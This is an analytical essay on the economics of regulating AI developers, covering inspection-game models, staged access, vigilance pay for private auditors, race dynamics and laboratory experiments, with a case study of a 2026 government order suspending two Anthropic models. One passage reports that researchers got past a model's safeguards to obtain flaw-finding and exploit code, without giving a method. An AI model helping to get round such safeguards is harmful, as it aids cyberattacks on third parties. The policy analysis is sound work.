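Let w be the chance that a developer is unsafe. A regulator that blocks pays a small cost k and gets no adoption revenue, because nobody can adopt. A passive regulator loses L, in blame or in real concern, for each unsafe system it lets through. An enforcing regulator catches every unsafe system and avoids this loss. The three choices earn the regulator:

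- passive: b_R − wL
- enforce: b_R − c_R + w(b_fo − v)
- block: −k

Comparing the regulator's three options in pairs shows when it chooses each. It is passive if wL < b_R + k and w(L + b_fo − v) < c_R. It enforces if w(L + b_fo − v) > c_R and c_R < b_R + k + w(b_fo − v). It blocks if wL > b_R + k and c_R > b_R + k + w(b_fo − v).

To see what this means, let the reward just cover the cost of punishment, so that b_fo − v is zero. Enforcement then costs the regulator c_R, and blocking costs it b_R + k, most of which is lost revenue. The regulator does nothing until the expected loss wL exceeds the cheaper of the two, and then it picks the cheaper one. With every developer unsafe and k = 0.1, blocking costs 4.1, and the regulator chooses as follows:

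| Loss per unsafe system (L) | c_R = 0.5 | c_R = 2 | c_R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enforce | passive | passive |
| 3 | enforce | enforce | passive |
| 10 | enforce | enforce | block |

When enforcement is expensive, the regulator therefore stays passive if it has little to fear from an accident, and resorts to blocking if it has a lot to fear.

The regulator's source of income matters just as much. An agency on a fixed grant loses no revenue when it blocks a system, even a good one, so blocking costs it 0.1 instead of 4.1. It would still be blamed for a harmful system that it let through. It would then block in all nine cells of the table, including the three where enforcement costs only 0.5. Adoption revenue seemed to be a corrupting influence when passive regulators received it, but here it protects users from a regulator that would otherwise block systems rather than examine them.

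Blocking also does nothing to make developers safer. A developer that expects a ban earns −0.5 if it builds safely and 0 if it doesn't, so it builds unsafely, as the regulator expected. The developer could avoid this outcome by taking on part of the evaluation cost, since it would earn 3.5 from a safe system if the regulator let it in. If it covered a little more than 0.9 of the evaluation cost of 5, by supplying test results or staff, the regulator would prefer evaluating the system to blocking it.

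### Limits that are cheap to enforce

Governments often ban or cap harmful activities where economic theory would recommend a tax. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain this by the cost of enforcement. Their example is the American "blue laws" that forbid the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A tax on Sunday sales would let people buy a drink if they wanted it enough to pay the tax, but an inspector would have to go through a shop's books to check that it had not recorded Sunday's sales as Saturday's. To enforce a ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open, and neighbours and competitors can also report shops that open illegally.

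In their model, an enforcer gains a private benefit from each conviction. Proving a violation in court is costly under either rule, but finding one is costly only under the tax. In the notation of the AI game, with b_fo as the benefit, v as the cost of proof and c_R as the cost of finding a violation, there are three cases:

- If b_fo > c_R + v, the enforcer will enforce the tax, which drives out only the firms that do more harm than good.
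- If b_fo lies between v and c_R + v, only a ban is enforceable. It shuts down good and bad firms alike.
- If b_fo < v, no rule is enforceable, and every firm carries on.

The first condition is also the one the reward must meet in the AI game when users adopt regardless. In that case, with c_R = 5 and v = 0.5, a rule about how developers build their systems needs a reward above 5.5, while a ban needs only 0.5. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the industry as a whole does more harm than good if unregulated, so in the middle case a crude ban is better than a precise rule that nobody enforces. Without that assumption, the ban could easily be worse than no regulation.

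They also consider paying enforcers more instead, but they are wary of this because higher rewards encourage enforcers to bring bad cases, which leads to more false convictions. Simple rules also make it easier for a superior to check an enforcer's work.

The argument carries over to AI only in part. Anyone can see whether a company is offering a chatbot to the public, just as anyone can see whether a shop is open. It is harder to see whether people are running a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) they have already downloaded. Alalawi and colleagues mention a more promising quantity to limit, the computing hardware used in training, because large physical installations are easier to monitor than software or data. But a cap on computing would be as crude as the Sunday ban, because it would treat careful and reckless developers of the same size alike.

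### Limited release and staged access

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator that can partly restrict access to a system by setting how many people may use it in each of two periods. Developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. Taxing a developer for the harm it causes therefore doesn't work well, because a developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no tax. The regulator could adjust the tax to correct for the developer's optimism if it knew the developer's beliefs, but a developer asked about them would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

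A cap on users avoids the problem because the regulator can set it using only its own beliefs. In the first period, the regulator allows full release if a user's benefit from the system exceeds the expected harm to everyone from that use. Otherwise, it allows a test on a limited number of people. In the second period, it repeats the comparison using what it has learned, and either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best possible outcome in their model.

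The size of the test balances learning against exposure. A test on m people reveals the risks with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain and α is a number below 1 that reflects how quickly larger tests add information. The best size is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected future benefit per person of deciding with better information, divided by the expected net harm of adding one person to the test. Take a population of a million, κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01. The regulator should then test on 2,500 people, with an even chance of learning the risks. If Λ doubles, it should test on all 10,000.

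This regulator pays nothing to evaluate systems or police the cap, so the result can't show that limited release is affordable. In a 2026 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues note that a fixed cost of testing would create a range of systems that nobody tests or releases, which would again restrict access. The policy also requires the regulator to be able to reverse the first release, which is unrealistic once developers have published a model's weights.

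The revision cites a real case of limited release, Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected firms its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so that they could repair their own and open-source code first. This put the firms and researchers left out at a disadvantage. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), they included independent researchers who look for flaws to earn bounties, and the models still available to them were considerably weaker.

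Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, asks how long such a head start should last. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A period of exclusive access gives the bank time to make repairs, and its liability for a breach determines how hard it works during that time.

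Full liability is not always best, because an attacker that expects quick repairs hurries, and the bank may then spend more on extra defence than that defence saves in expected harm. If the bank gets a longer head start, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can respond to the incentive while the attacker is still locked out. But a longer head start also makes everyone else wait for the model. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it at once, depending on how large these effects are.

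Staged access is attractive to a regulator with expensive enforcement because it is easy to check. The rule is a list of approved users and a date. Liability then leaves most of the work to the bank, which knows its own software better than any regulator could.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

A government did block a frontier AI model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models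 for everyone.

The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Customers wanted the models and Anthropic wanted to supply them, but the state stopped it, which is different from the restricted access in the simulations. The third action in the illustration is a much closer match. The question is whether the state acted because of a high cost of finding out whether the model was safe or because of a high expected loss from letting it through.

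There is some evidence that blocking a frontier AI model took very little effort, while evaluating it properly would have required preparation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the department can impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been no preparation for an evaluation, and complained in remarks carried by the business news site PYMNTS of "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". The AI news outlet Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, likewise objected that the order rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger.

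The episode's ending also fits. Anthropic took on part of the work by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls after its researchers tested the safeguards.

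But those researchers belonged to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department had the means to evaluate the safeguards and could do so in less than three weeks. If cost had been the main obstacle, the government would probably have treated every model that was hard to assess in a similar way. Rozenshtein writes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities in cyberattacks.

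The government gave national security as its reason. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, described this as enabling a cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The White House called the bans "a last resort", according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

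Anthropic disputes how serious the danger was. It reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the ban kept very little from attackers. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

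A third possibility is that the government singled out Anthropic's models because of an earlier dispute, rather than because of cost or security. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The law and policy site Just Security found the government's reason for singling out the models unclear, and reported speculation that this dispute was behind it. In the illustration, a hostile official would have a negative blocking cost, meaning that the official gains from blocking.

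Security fears probably explain why the government acted, though hostility may have made it act sooner. The cost of enforcement better explains the form of the action. The government was worried about particular outputs that might help an attacker, but it could ban access just by sending a letter, whereas a rule about outputs would have required someone to test the safeguards. The ban was cruder than intended because even sorting users by nationality was too difficult at short notice. An agency with a trained team and a standard test for such reports might have found out within days whether weaker models could produce the same outputs.

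The government's next step was closer to staged access. When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. The government cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that, after what had happened to Anthropic, such requests were voluntary in name only.

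The administration finished a formal framework for these decisions in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without the framework, they also can't tell whether officials are testing a delayed model or merely holding it back.

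## Paying regulators for vigilance, and the risk of over-regulation

A government that cannot tell how carefully its private regulators work can still tie their pay to what it later observes AI companies doing. Bova and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Bounty pay rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. Vigilance pay goes to every regulator except those that missed unsafe conduct they should have found. The 2024 journal version uses the same model but calls the regulators "auditors" and the bounties "adversarial incentives".

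### Developers who watch their regulator

In this model, the private regulator moves first and chooses its quality. A high-quality regulator detects unsafe development with probability p_h (0.6 in the main example), and a low-quality one with probability p_l (usually zero). Before any government payment, the high-quality regulator's net profit is r_h = −1 and the low-quality regulator's is r_l = 0. The difference, 1, is the enforcement cost.

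Developers see the regulator's quality before they decide how to build. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditional, which means that they build safely only under a high-quality regulator. With g as the government's payment per company, a regulator earns:

| Developers | Bounty pay, high quality | Bounty pay, low quality | Vigilance pay, high quality | Vigilance pay, low quality |
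|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | r_h | r_l | r_h + g | r_l + g |
| always unsafe | r_h + g p_h | r_l + g p_l | r_h + g p_h² | r_l + g p_l² |
| conditional | r_h | r_l + g p_l | r_h + g | r_l + g p_l² |

The squares probably reflect the fact that companies compete in pairs, so a regulator keeps its vigilance pay only if it catches both. At g = 1.2, the figures are:

| Developers | Bounty pay, high quality | Bounty pay, low quality | Vigilance pay, high quality | Vigilance pay, low quality |
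|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

### Why bounty pay fails

Backward induction solves a game of this kind by starting from the last move. If the high-quality detection rate is enough to deter developers, they play the conditional strategy, building safely under a high-quality regulator and unsafely under a low-quality one. A regulator that foresees this expects to catch nobody if it invests in quality. Its payoff would be −1 with high quality and 0 with low quality, so it chooses low quality and developers build unsafely.

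Raising the bounty g does not help, because g does not appear in the high-quality regulator's payoff. If low-quality regulators catch the occasional violation, a bigger bounty makes matters worse by rewarding them for violations that their own low quality encouraged. At p_l = 0.2 and g = 1.2, a low-quality regulator earns 0.24 this way.

Bounties reward high quality only if g exceeds 1/0.6 (about 1.67) and developers are unsafe whatever the regulator does. In the three-player model, rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers at least produced periods of enforcement, because developers could not react to a regulator's choice before making their own.

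Bova and colleagues give two more reasons for avoiding bounties. Bounties give regulators a motive to exaggerate or invent violations when the industry is safe, and an adversarial relationship could alienate the safety advocates who work inside AI companies. They also warn that a reputation system can unintentionally act as a bounty if regulators win business by reporting more violations.

Bug bounties, which reward outside researchers for finding flaws in a company's software, don't have this problem. The company offers the money because it wants to know about the flaws, and nobody punishes it for having them. But if a regulator fined companies based on bug-bounty reports, the scheme could resemble the bounty pay in the model.

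### When vigilance pay works

Under vigilance pay, a high-quality regulator facing conditional developers earns r_h + g, and a low-quality one earns r_l + g p_l². High quality is therefore the better choice if

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

When low-quality regulators detect nothing, the payment g only has to exceed the enforcement cost of 1. Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2 to make regulators learn faster. The payment must be larger if low-quality regulators are partly competent, because they then sometimes keep it. At p_l = 0.5, g must exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would not be enough.

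The government can afford to pay regulators for vigilance only when enforcement is cheap, because it makes the payment for every company, including the safe ones. If high-quality regulation cost a regulator 5, the government would have to pay more than 5 per company for as long as it wanted to keep the deterrent.

The appendix to the journal version reports that replacing a fifth of the vigilance pay with bounties destroys the market for high-quality audits, while replacing a tenth only weakens it a little. The results differ because vigilance pay must exceed the enforcement cost for regulators to gain from high quality. Replacing a fifth of the original 1.2 leaves 0.96, just below that cost, while replacing a tenth leaves 1.08, just above it. With a total budget of 1.5, replacing a fifth would leave 1.2 in vigilance pay, and regulators would still gain from high quality.

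The advantage of vigilance pay depends on whether developers can see how good their regulator is. In the earlier game between one regulator and one developer, neither sees the other's choice in advance. A passive regulator on vigilance pay loses its payment of g with probability w, the violation rate, so enforcing gains it wg − c_R. A bounty of g gives the same gain. Both schemes therefore lead to a violation rate of c_R/g, but vigilance pay costs the government more. With c_R = 0.5, g = 1.5 and no cost of punishing, a third of developers are unsafe under either scheme, while the government spends 0.17 per developer on bounties or 1.17 on vigilance pay.

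AI companies can plausibly judge their regulators, since they know which tests a regulator runs and what it asks for. They are certainly better placed to do so than ordinary users, on whom conditional trust relies.

### How long does high quality last?

The backward-induction result assumes that everyone reasons ahead. Bova and colleagues also model 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by imitation, with rare mutations, in a race where unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 per cent chance of a disaster. The calculation here uses a learning rate β of 0.02 for companies, whose payoffs run to dozens of units, and 2.2 for regulators. At 2.2, a regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of copying a peer that earns one unit more. With g = 1.2, the takeover probabilities give the following long-run shares of time.

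| Regulators | Developers | Bounty pay | Vigilance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| high quality | conditional, so safe | 0% | 60% |
| high quality | always safe | 0% | 1% |
| high quality | always unsafe | 0% | 0% |
| low quality | always safe | 0% | 3% |
| low quality | conditional, so unsafe | 50% | 3% |
| low quality | always unsafe | 50% | 33% |

Bounties achieve nothing here. Raising them to 2 would make high-quality regulation profitable when developers are always unsafe, but the share of time developers are safe would rise only to about 5 per cent, because they learn to be safe only when a good regulator is present. Vigilance pay does much better, keeping developers safe 64 per cent of the time, but it does not guarantee safety.

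Paying regulators for vigilance fails when developers become too reliable. Under a high-quality regulator, conditional and always-safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so always-safe developers can replace conditional ones by chance. A low-quality regulator then keeps its payment because there is no unsafe development for it to miss. It earns 1.2, while a high-quality regulator earns 0.2, so other regulators copy it. Developers then discover that no regulator is checking and start developing unsafely.

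Recovery is slow because the payment doesn't cover the cost of high-quality enforcement once developers are always unsafe. A high-quality regulator catches both members of a pair only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time, so it keeps 1.2 × 0.36 = 0.43 on average, less than the enforcement cost of 1. Regulators start investing again only after developers have drifted back to watching them.

A larger payment would remove this trap. Under the formula in the payoff table, g must exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, for regulators to prefer high quality even when developers are always unsafe. Raising g from 1.2 to 2 would cut the share of time that developers are unsafe only from 36 to 33 per cent, but raising it to 3 would cut it to about 9 per cent. Bova and colleagues report that regulators already prefer high quality at g = 2 when developers are always unsafe. This would be true if a high-quality regulator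 kept 60 per cent of its pay instead of 36 per cent, so either the table or the simulation probably contains an error.

When the journal version reduces the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10, their behaviour becomes more erratic and vigilance pay does less to reduce risk. Reducing the number of auditors makes no difference, though the model leaves out competition between auditors. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so the main results are probably too optimistic for it.

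### Who checks the regulators?

The government can withdraw a payment only if it knows that a regulator missed something. Vigilance pay therefore seems to move the cost of enforcement to the government, which has to evaluate AI to check the regulators' work. The government hired private regulators because it finds that evaluation hard.

Bova and colleagues accept this. They present regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation, and write that the government must understand cutting-edge systems, monitor AI incidents and be able to check companies independently. They also argue that such monitoring makes it harder for companies to capture their regulators, for instance by rewarding approvals.

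This is a reasonable answer, but it has a price that the model leaves out. Suppose the government discovers a missed violation only with probability m. With p_l = 0, a low-quality regulator facing conditional developers then keeps its payment with probability 1 − m, and high quality pays only if

g > (r_l − r_h) / m.

With an enforcement cost of 1, the payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of all misses, and 10 if it discovers a tenth. The government also has to pay for the monitoring.

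A fine on negligent regulators could replace most of that payment. If g is 1, which just covers a good regulator's costs, and the government discovers a tenth of all misses, a fine of more than 9 makes high quality the better choice. In the appendix to the journal version, a large enough penalty can eliminate low-quality auditing at all but the lowest levels of risk. But a good auditor with a 60 per cent detection rate might be fined for honest misses, and might leave the market rather than take that risk.

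Regulators have to predict whether a system is dangerous, but a government checking their work can often wait to see whether the system does damage. This could make checking much cheaper for frequent, visible harms such as discriminatory lending. Waiting is little use against rare catastrophes, because the first clear evidence that regulators missed a danger may be the disaster itself.

Bova and colleagues point out that if auditing deters unsafe practices, there will be few incidents by which to judge auditors. Governments might instead judge them by how well they spot small deviations from the rules, which may not predict how well they would spot a serious danger.

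The model also leaves out the government's own incentive to stay vigilant. It assumes an outside government that always discovers misses and always withdraws the pay. A real monitoring office, like any inspector, would be tempted to cut back once it stopped finding anything. Laws that make information easy to obtain would help. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses regulatory markets alongside registration schemes for frontier models and for autonomous AI agents. With a register, the government would at least know which systems to watch.

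### The race between developers

The model by Bova and colleagues also includes situations in which society is better off if developers take risks than if they develop safely. These situations come from a model of a race to develop a new AI capability, which Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) explain in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

Two developers compete for a large prize, B, that takes a safe developer W rounds of work to reach. An unsafe developer works s times as fast, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability p_r because of a disaster. Let p = 1 − p_r be its chance of avoiding one. With B/W = 100, and leaving out the small cost of safety and the small benefits earned along the way, the average payoffs per round are:

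| | Other developer is safe | Other developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 100ps | 50ps |

Two safe developers together earn 100, and two unsafe ones earn 100ps. The pair is therefore better off safe if ps is below 1, that is, if the disaster risk p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

In large populations, imitation favours the strategy that earns more when half of the competitors are safe and half are unsafe. Unsafe development earns more if 150ps exceeds 50, so developers learn to choose safety only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

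Bova and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone, where safety is better for developers as a group but they don't choose it. At s = 1.5, the zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to 0.78. At a risk of 0.5, two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 37.5 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 75.

Bova and colleagues write that safety wins when p is greater than 1/(3s) and that society prefers it when p is greater than 1/s, but both conditions should say "less than". Their payoff table also omits the factor s from the earnings of a lone unsafe developer. The thresholds in Han and colleagues' paper are correct.

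### When deterrence goes too far

Below the dilemma zone, at s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers together earn 135, compared with 100 for two safe ones. Enforcement that makes developers act safely here is over-regulation, because it suppresses fast development whose benefits exceed its risks.

A regulator can cause this by being too good at its job. Suppose that an unsafe developer, once caught, has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one, and that two unsafe developers who are both caught earn nothing. This is how Bova and colleagues describe their main case. Developers under a high-quality regulator then choose safety at any disaster risk above these levels:

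| Detection rate | Speed advantage of 1.5 | Speed advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| society's preferred threshold | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With a detection rate of 0.6, developers' behaviour matches society's preference almost perfectly at both speeds, which explains why Bova and colleagues find that about 0.6 works best. At 0.8, developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 act safely even when acting unsafely carries no risk.

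The ideal detection rate depends on the punishment. If a regulator could bar unsafe developers from the race, a detection rate of 0.45 would be enough to match society's threshold. If it could only slow them to the speed of a safe developer, it would need a rate of 0.73. Bova and colleagues prefer lighter punishments to worse detection, which seems right, since a regulator that deliberately overlooked dangers would be hard to defend. They also think detection rates for new AI systems are more likely to be too low than too high.

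Generous pay is the other cause of over-regulation. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.1, the speed advantage is 1.5 and the detection rate is 0.6. Developers are then unsafe even under a high-quality regulator. At g = 1.2, regulators stop investing in quality because they keep too little of the pay, and the two developers together earn 135. At g = 3, regulators keep investing and slow down the developers they catch, and the two together earn only 86, less than if both had been safe. The payment that prevents long unsafe periods in the dilemma zone therefore reduces developers' earnings where the risk is low.

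Bova and colleagues regard the market's ability to fail as a strength. When they replace the market with a government regulator that always enforces at the same detection rate, unsafe development disappears from the dilemma zone, but over-regulation outside it becomes much worse. The comparison is a little unfair, because they assume the government agency cannot stop enforcing. The self-interested regulators in the three-player model stop readily, and an agency with some discretion could leave low-risk technologies alone.

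The bigger weakness is how the model measures welfare. It adds up the companies' payoffs, and a disaster lowers only the payoff of the company that causes it. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and that skipping safety makes development four times as fast. Safety regulation then counts as mostly over-regulation, because a half chance of four times the gains is worth more than certain gains at normal speed. People outside the company, whose losses the model leaves out, might not agree.

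Suppose a disaster also does outsiders harm worth h times the prize. Society then prefers safety if

p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h).

At s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, and to 0.06 if they lose five times as much. Bova and colleagues similarly conclude in their own extension that once the harm to outsiders is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and both higher pay for regulators and higher detection rates are justified. Too little enforcement is therefore probably a greater danger than too much for the technologies that worry people most.

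### Sanctions only for broken promises

Regulators seldom know the disaster risk or the speed advantage until a technology is in wide use, when it is harder to control. This makes it hard to enforce safety only where it is worthwhile. To address this, Han and colleagues propose letting developers promise one another to build safely, and sanctioning only those that break the promise.

The model includes five kinds of developer. Two never make promises, and one of these is always safe while the other is openly unsafe. The other three make promises. One breaks them, one keeps them but leaves punishment to others, and one keeps them and punishes partners that break theirs. The two that keep their promises build unsafely if their partner refuses to commit.

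This last rule is the main reason the scheme works. Two committed developers earn 50 each. If either refuses, both build unsafely and earn 50ps each. Ignoring its small cost, commitment is therefore better for each developer exactly when ps is below 1, which is also when safety is better for the pair. At s = 1.5, refusing earns 30 if the disaster risk is 0.6 and 67.5 if it is 0.1, compared with 50 for committing. The developers therefore make the right choice without the regulator having to estimate anything.

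A sanction on all unsafe development that lowers a developer's speed by 1 cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, slower than a safe one, so everyone builds safely even when the risk is zero. With voluntary commitments, by contrast, Han and colleagues find that openly unsafe developers dominate when the risk is low. Those who commit and punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks developers are safe without promising anything. The pattern is similar whether the partner or an institution punishes. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, likewise reports that sanctions on all unsafe development reduce useful innovation, while sanctions on broken commitments avoid this.

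Enforcement is still necessary, because a developer that promises safety and secretly cuts corners would win the race against an honest partner. These cheats persist in the simulations when punishment is weak or places a heavy burden on the punisher. When an institution does the punishing, the model assumes that it detects every broken promise and leaves out its costs, so the results cannot show that a self-interested regulator would enforce the commitments. Voluntary commitments might still reduce a regulator's workload, since it would have to monitor only the developers who had signed.

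Commitments also do not protect outsiders, because two developers have no reason to commit if speed benefits them both and other people bear most of the risk. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest using commitments alongside government targets, with private regulators checking both. The model also considers developers only in pairs. In a race between ten companies, one company that refused to commit might release the other nine from their promises.

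### Weak standards that lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that even perfect enforcement can reduce safety if the standard is too low and applies to the wrong company. Its model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and neither can sell a system that falls short.

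In the simplest version, the generalist raises safety from zero to β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The finished product earns revenue equal to its safety, β₁. If the two share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The generalist can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. The generalist earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than before, while the specialist's profit falls to 0.04. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4 even though every company complies with the rule.

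With equal revenue shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by contributing as before, and above 0.5, the rule raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak standard backfires. If the companies can renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, nearly doubles the generalist's profit and leaves the specialist with nothing. Larger simulations, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, produce the same effect.

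The remedy is to regulate both companies. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. Both would have liked to make this bargain without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

This solution depends on enforcement against both companies, and more heavily against the generalist. Once the generalist has reached 0.5, the specialist could earn an extra 0.06 by stopping at 0.75. The generalist could earn an extra 0.16 by contributing only 0.29 and leaving the specialist to make up the rest. The expected penalties have to exceed these gains. If a regulator found general-purpose models too expensive to inspect and checked only the products built on them, it would not be policing the company with more to gain from falling short.

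## Experiments with people, auditors and language models

The inspection game predicts that a regulator's costs and rewards determine how often developers break the rules, while the developers' costs and penalties affect only how often the regulator inspects. Researchers have tested this with people in laboratories, and related ideas with environmental auditors in India and with language models. None of these studies observed an AI regulator. The Indian trial is probably the best evidence, because auditors and factories had their own money at stake, but it changed several incentives at once. The laboratory games changed one incentive at a time, but the stakes were low and the players inexperienced. Only the language-model experiments varied the enforcement cost, and their results are the hardest to interpret.

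### Higher penalties in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested Tsebelis's claim that a larger penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. Half of the 196 participants could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to check on them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) appears to analyse the same data and describes the game in detail.

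In each of 30 periods, a computer put the participants into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on an inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a thief was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low punishment and the other with the high one.

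An inspection cost half as much as the reward for a catch, so the standard formula predicts theft half the time under either punishment. It also predicts that inspections will fall from 83 per cent (5/6) to 20 per cent (5/25) when the punishment rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the period averages.

| Punishment | Order | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
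|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| low | high first | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| high | low first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| high | high first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Rauhut (2006), in the slides *Crime and Punishment*, estimates that the higher punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a 63-point fall in inspections.

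These two departures from the theory are connected. When the punishment was low, inspectors checked roughly 55 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 83, so a thief could expect to lose about 3.3 points for a gain of 5. When the punishment was high, they checked roughly 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, which raised the expected loss to about 10 points, more than the gain. Potential thieves stole less when the expected loss was higher, though many still stole when it exceeded the gain. Tsebelis's paradox requires inspectors to cut back enough to cancel out the higher penalty, but these inspectors cut back less than that.

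Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. Simulated players who only calculated behaved as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. The fit is good, but a predicted theft rate of 50 per cent is a poor test, because people tossing coins would produce the same rate.

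Slow learning may also be part of the explanation. Rauhut (2009) found that people learn slowly in this game, and 15 periods at each punishment level may have been too few for inspectors to discover how far they could cut back inspections. A real agency with a fixed staff and an annual budget would probably be slow to cut back too. Larger fines for AI companies could then deter violations for several years, even if the effect eventually faded.

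In *Encouraging compliance* (2014), Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines with bonuses for good behaviour. Standard theory predicts that fines will reduce violations in their game and that bonuses will increase them. If the authority that inspects also has to pay the bonus, each inspection of a compliant person costs it more, so it has less reason to inspect. In the experiment, fines reduced violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted. A scheme that paid AI companies for passing inspections might therefore do less harm than the theory suggests.

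### Rewarding the inspectors

The more important prediction for AI regulation is that violations fall when inspectors have more to gain from catching them. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this in a similar game with 200 participants. In theory, a larger reward for catching thieves reduces theft without changing the number of inspections. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more often.

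This supports the claim that a regulator's payoffs affect compliance. It also suggests that raising the reward might cost more than the theory implies. In theory, enforcement spending stays the same when the reward rises, but it would increase if real regulators responded as these participants did.

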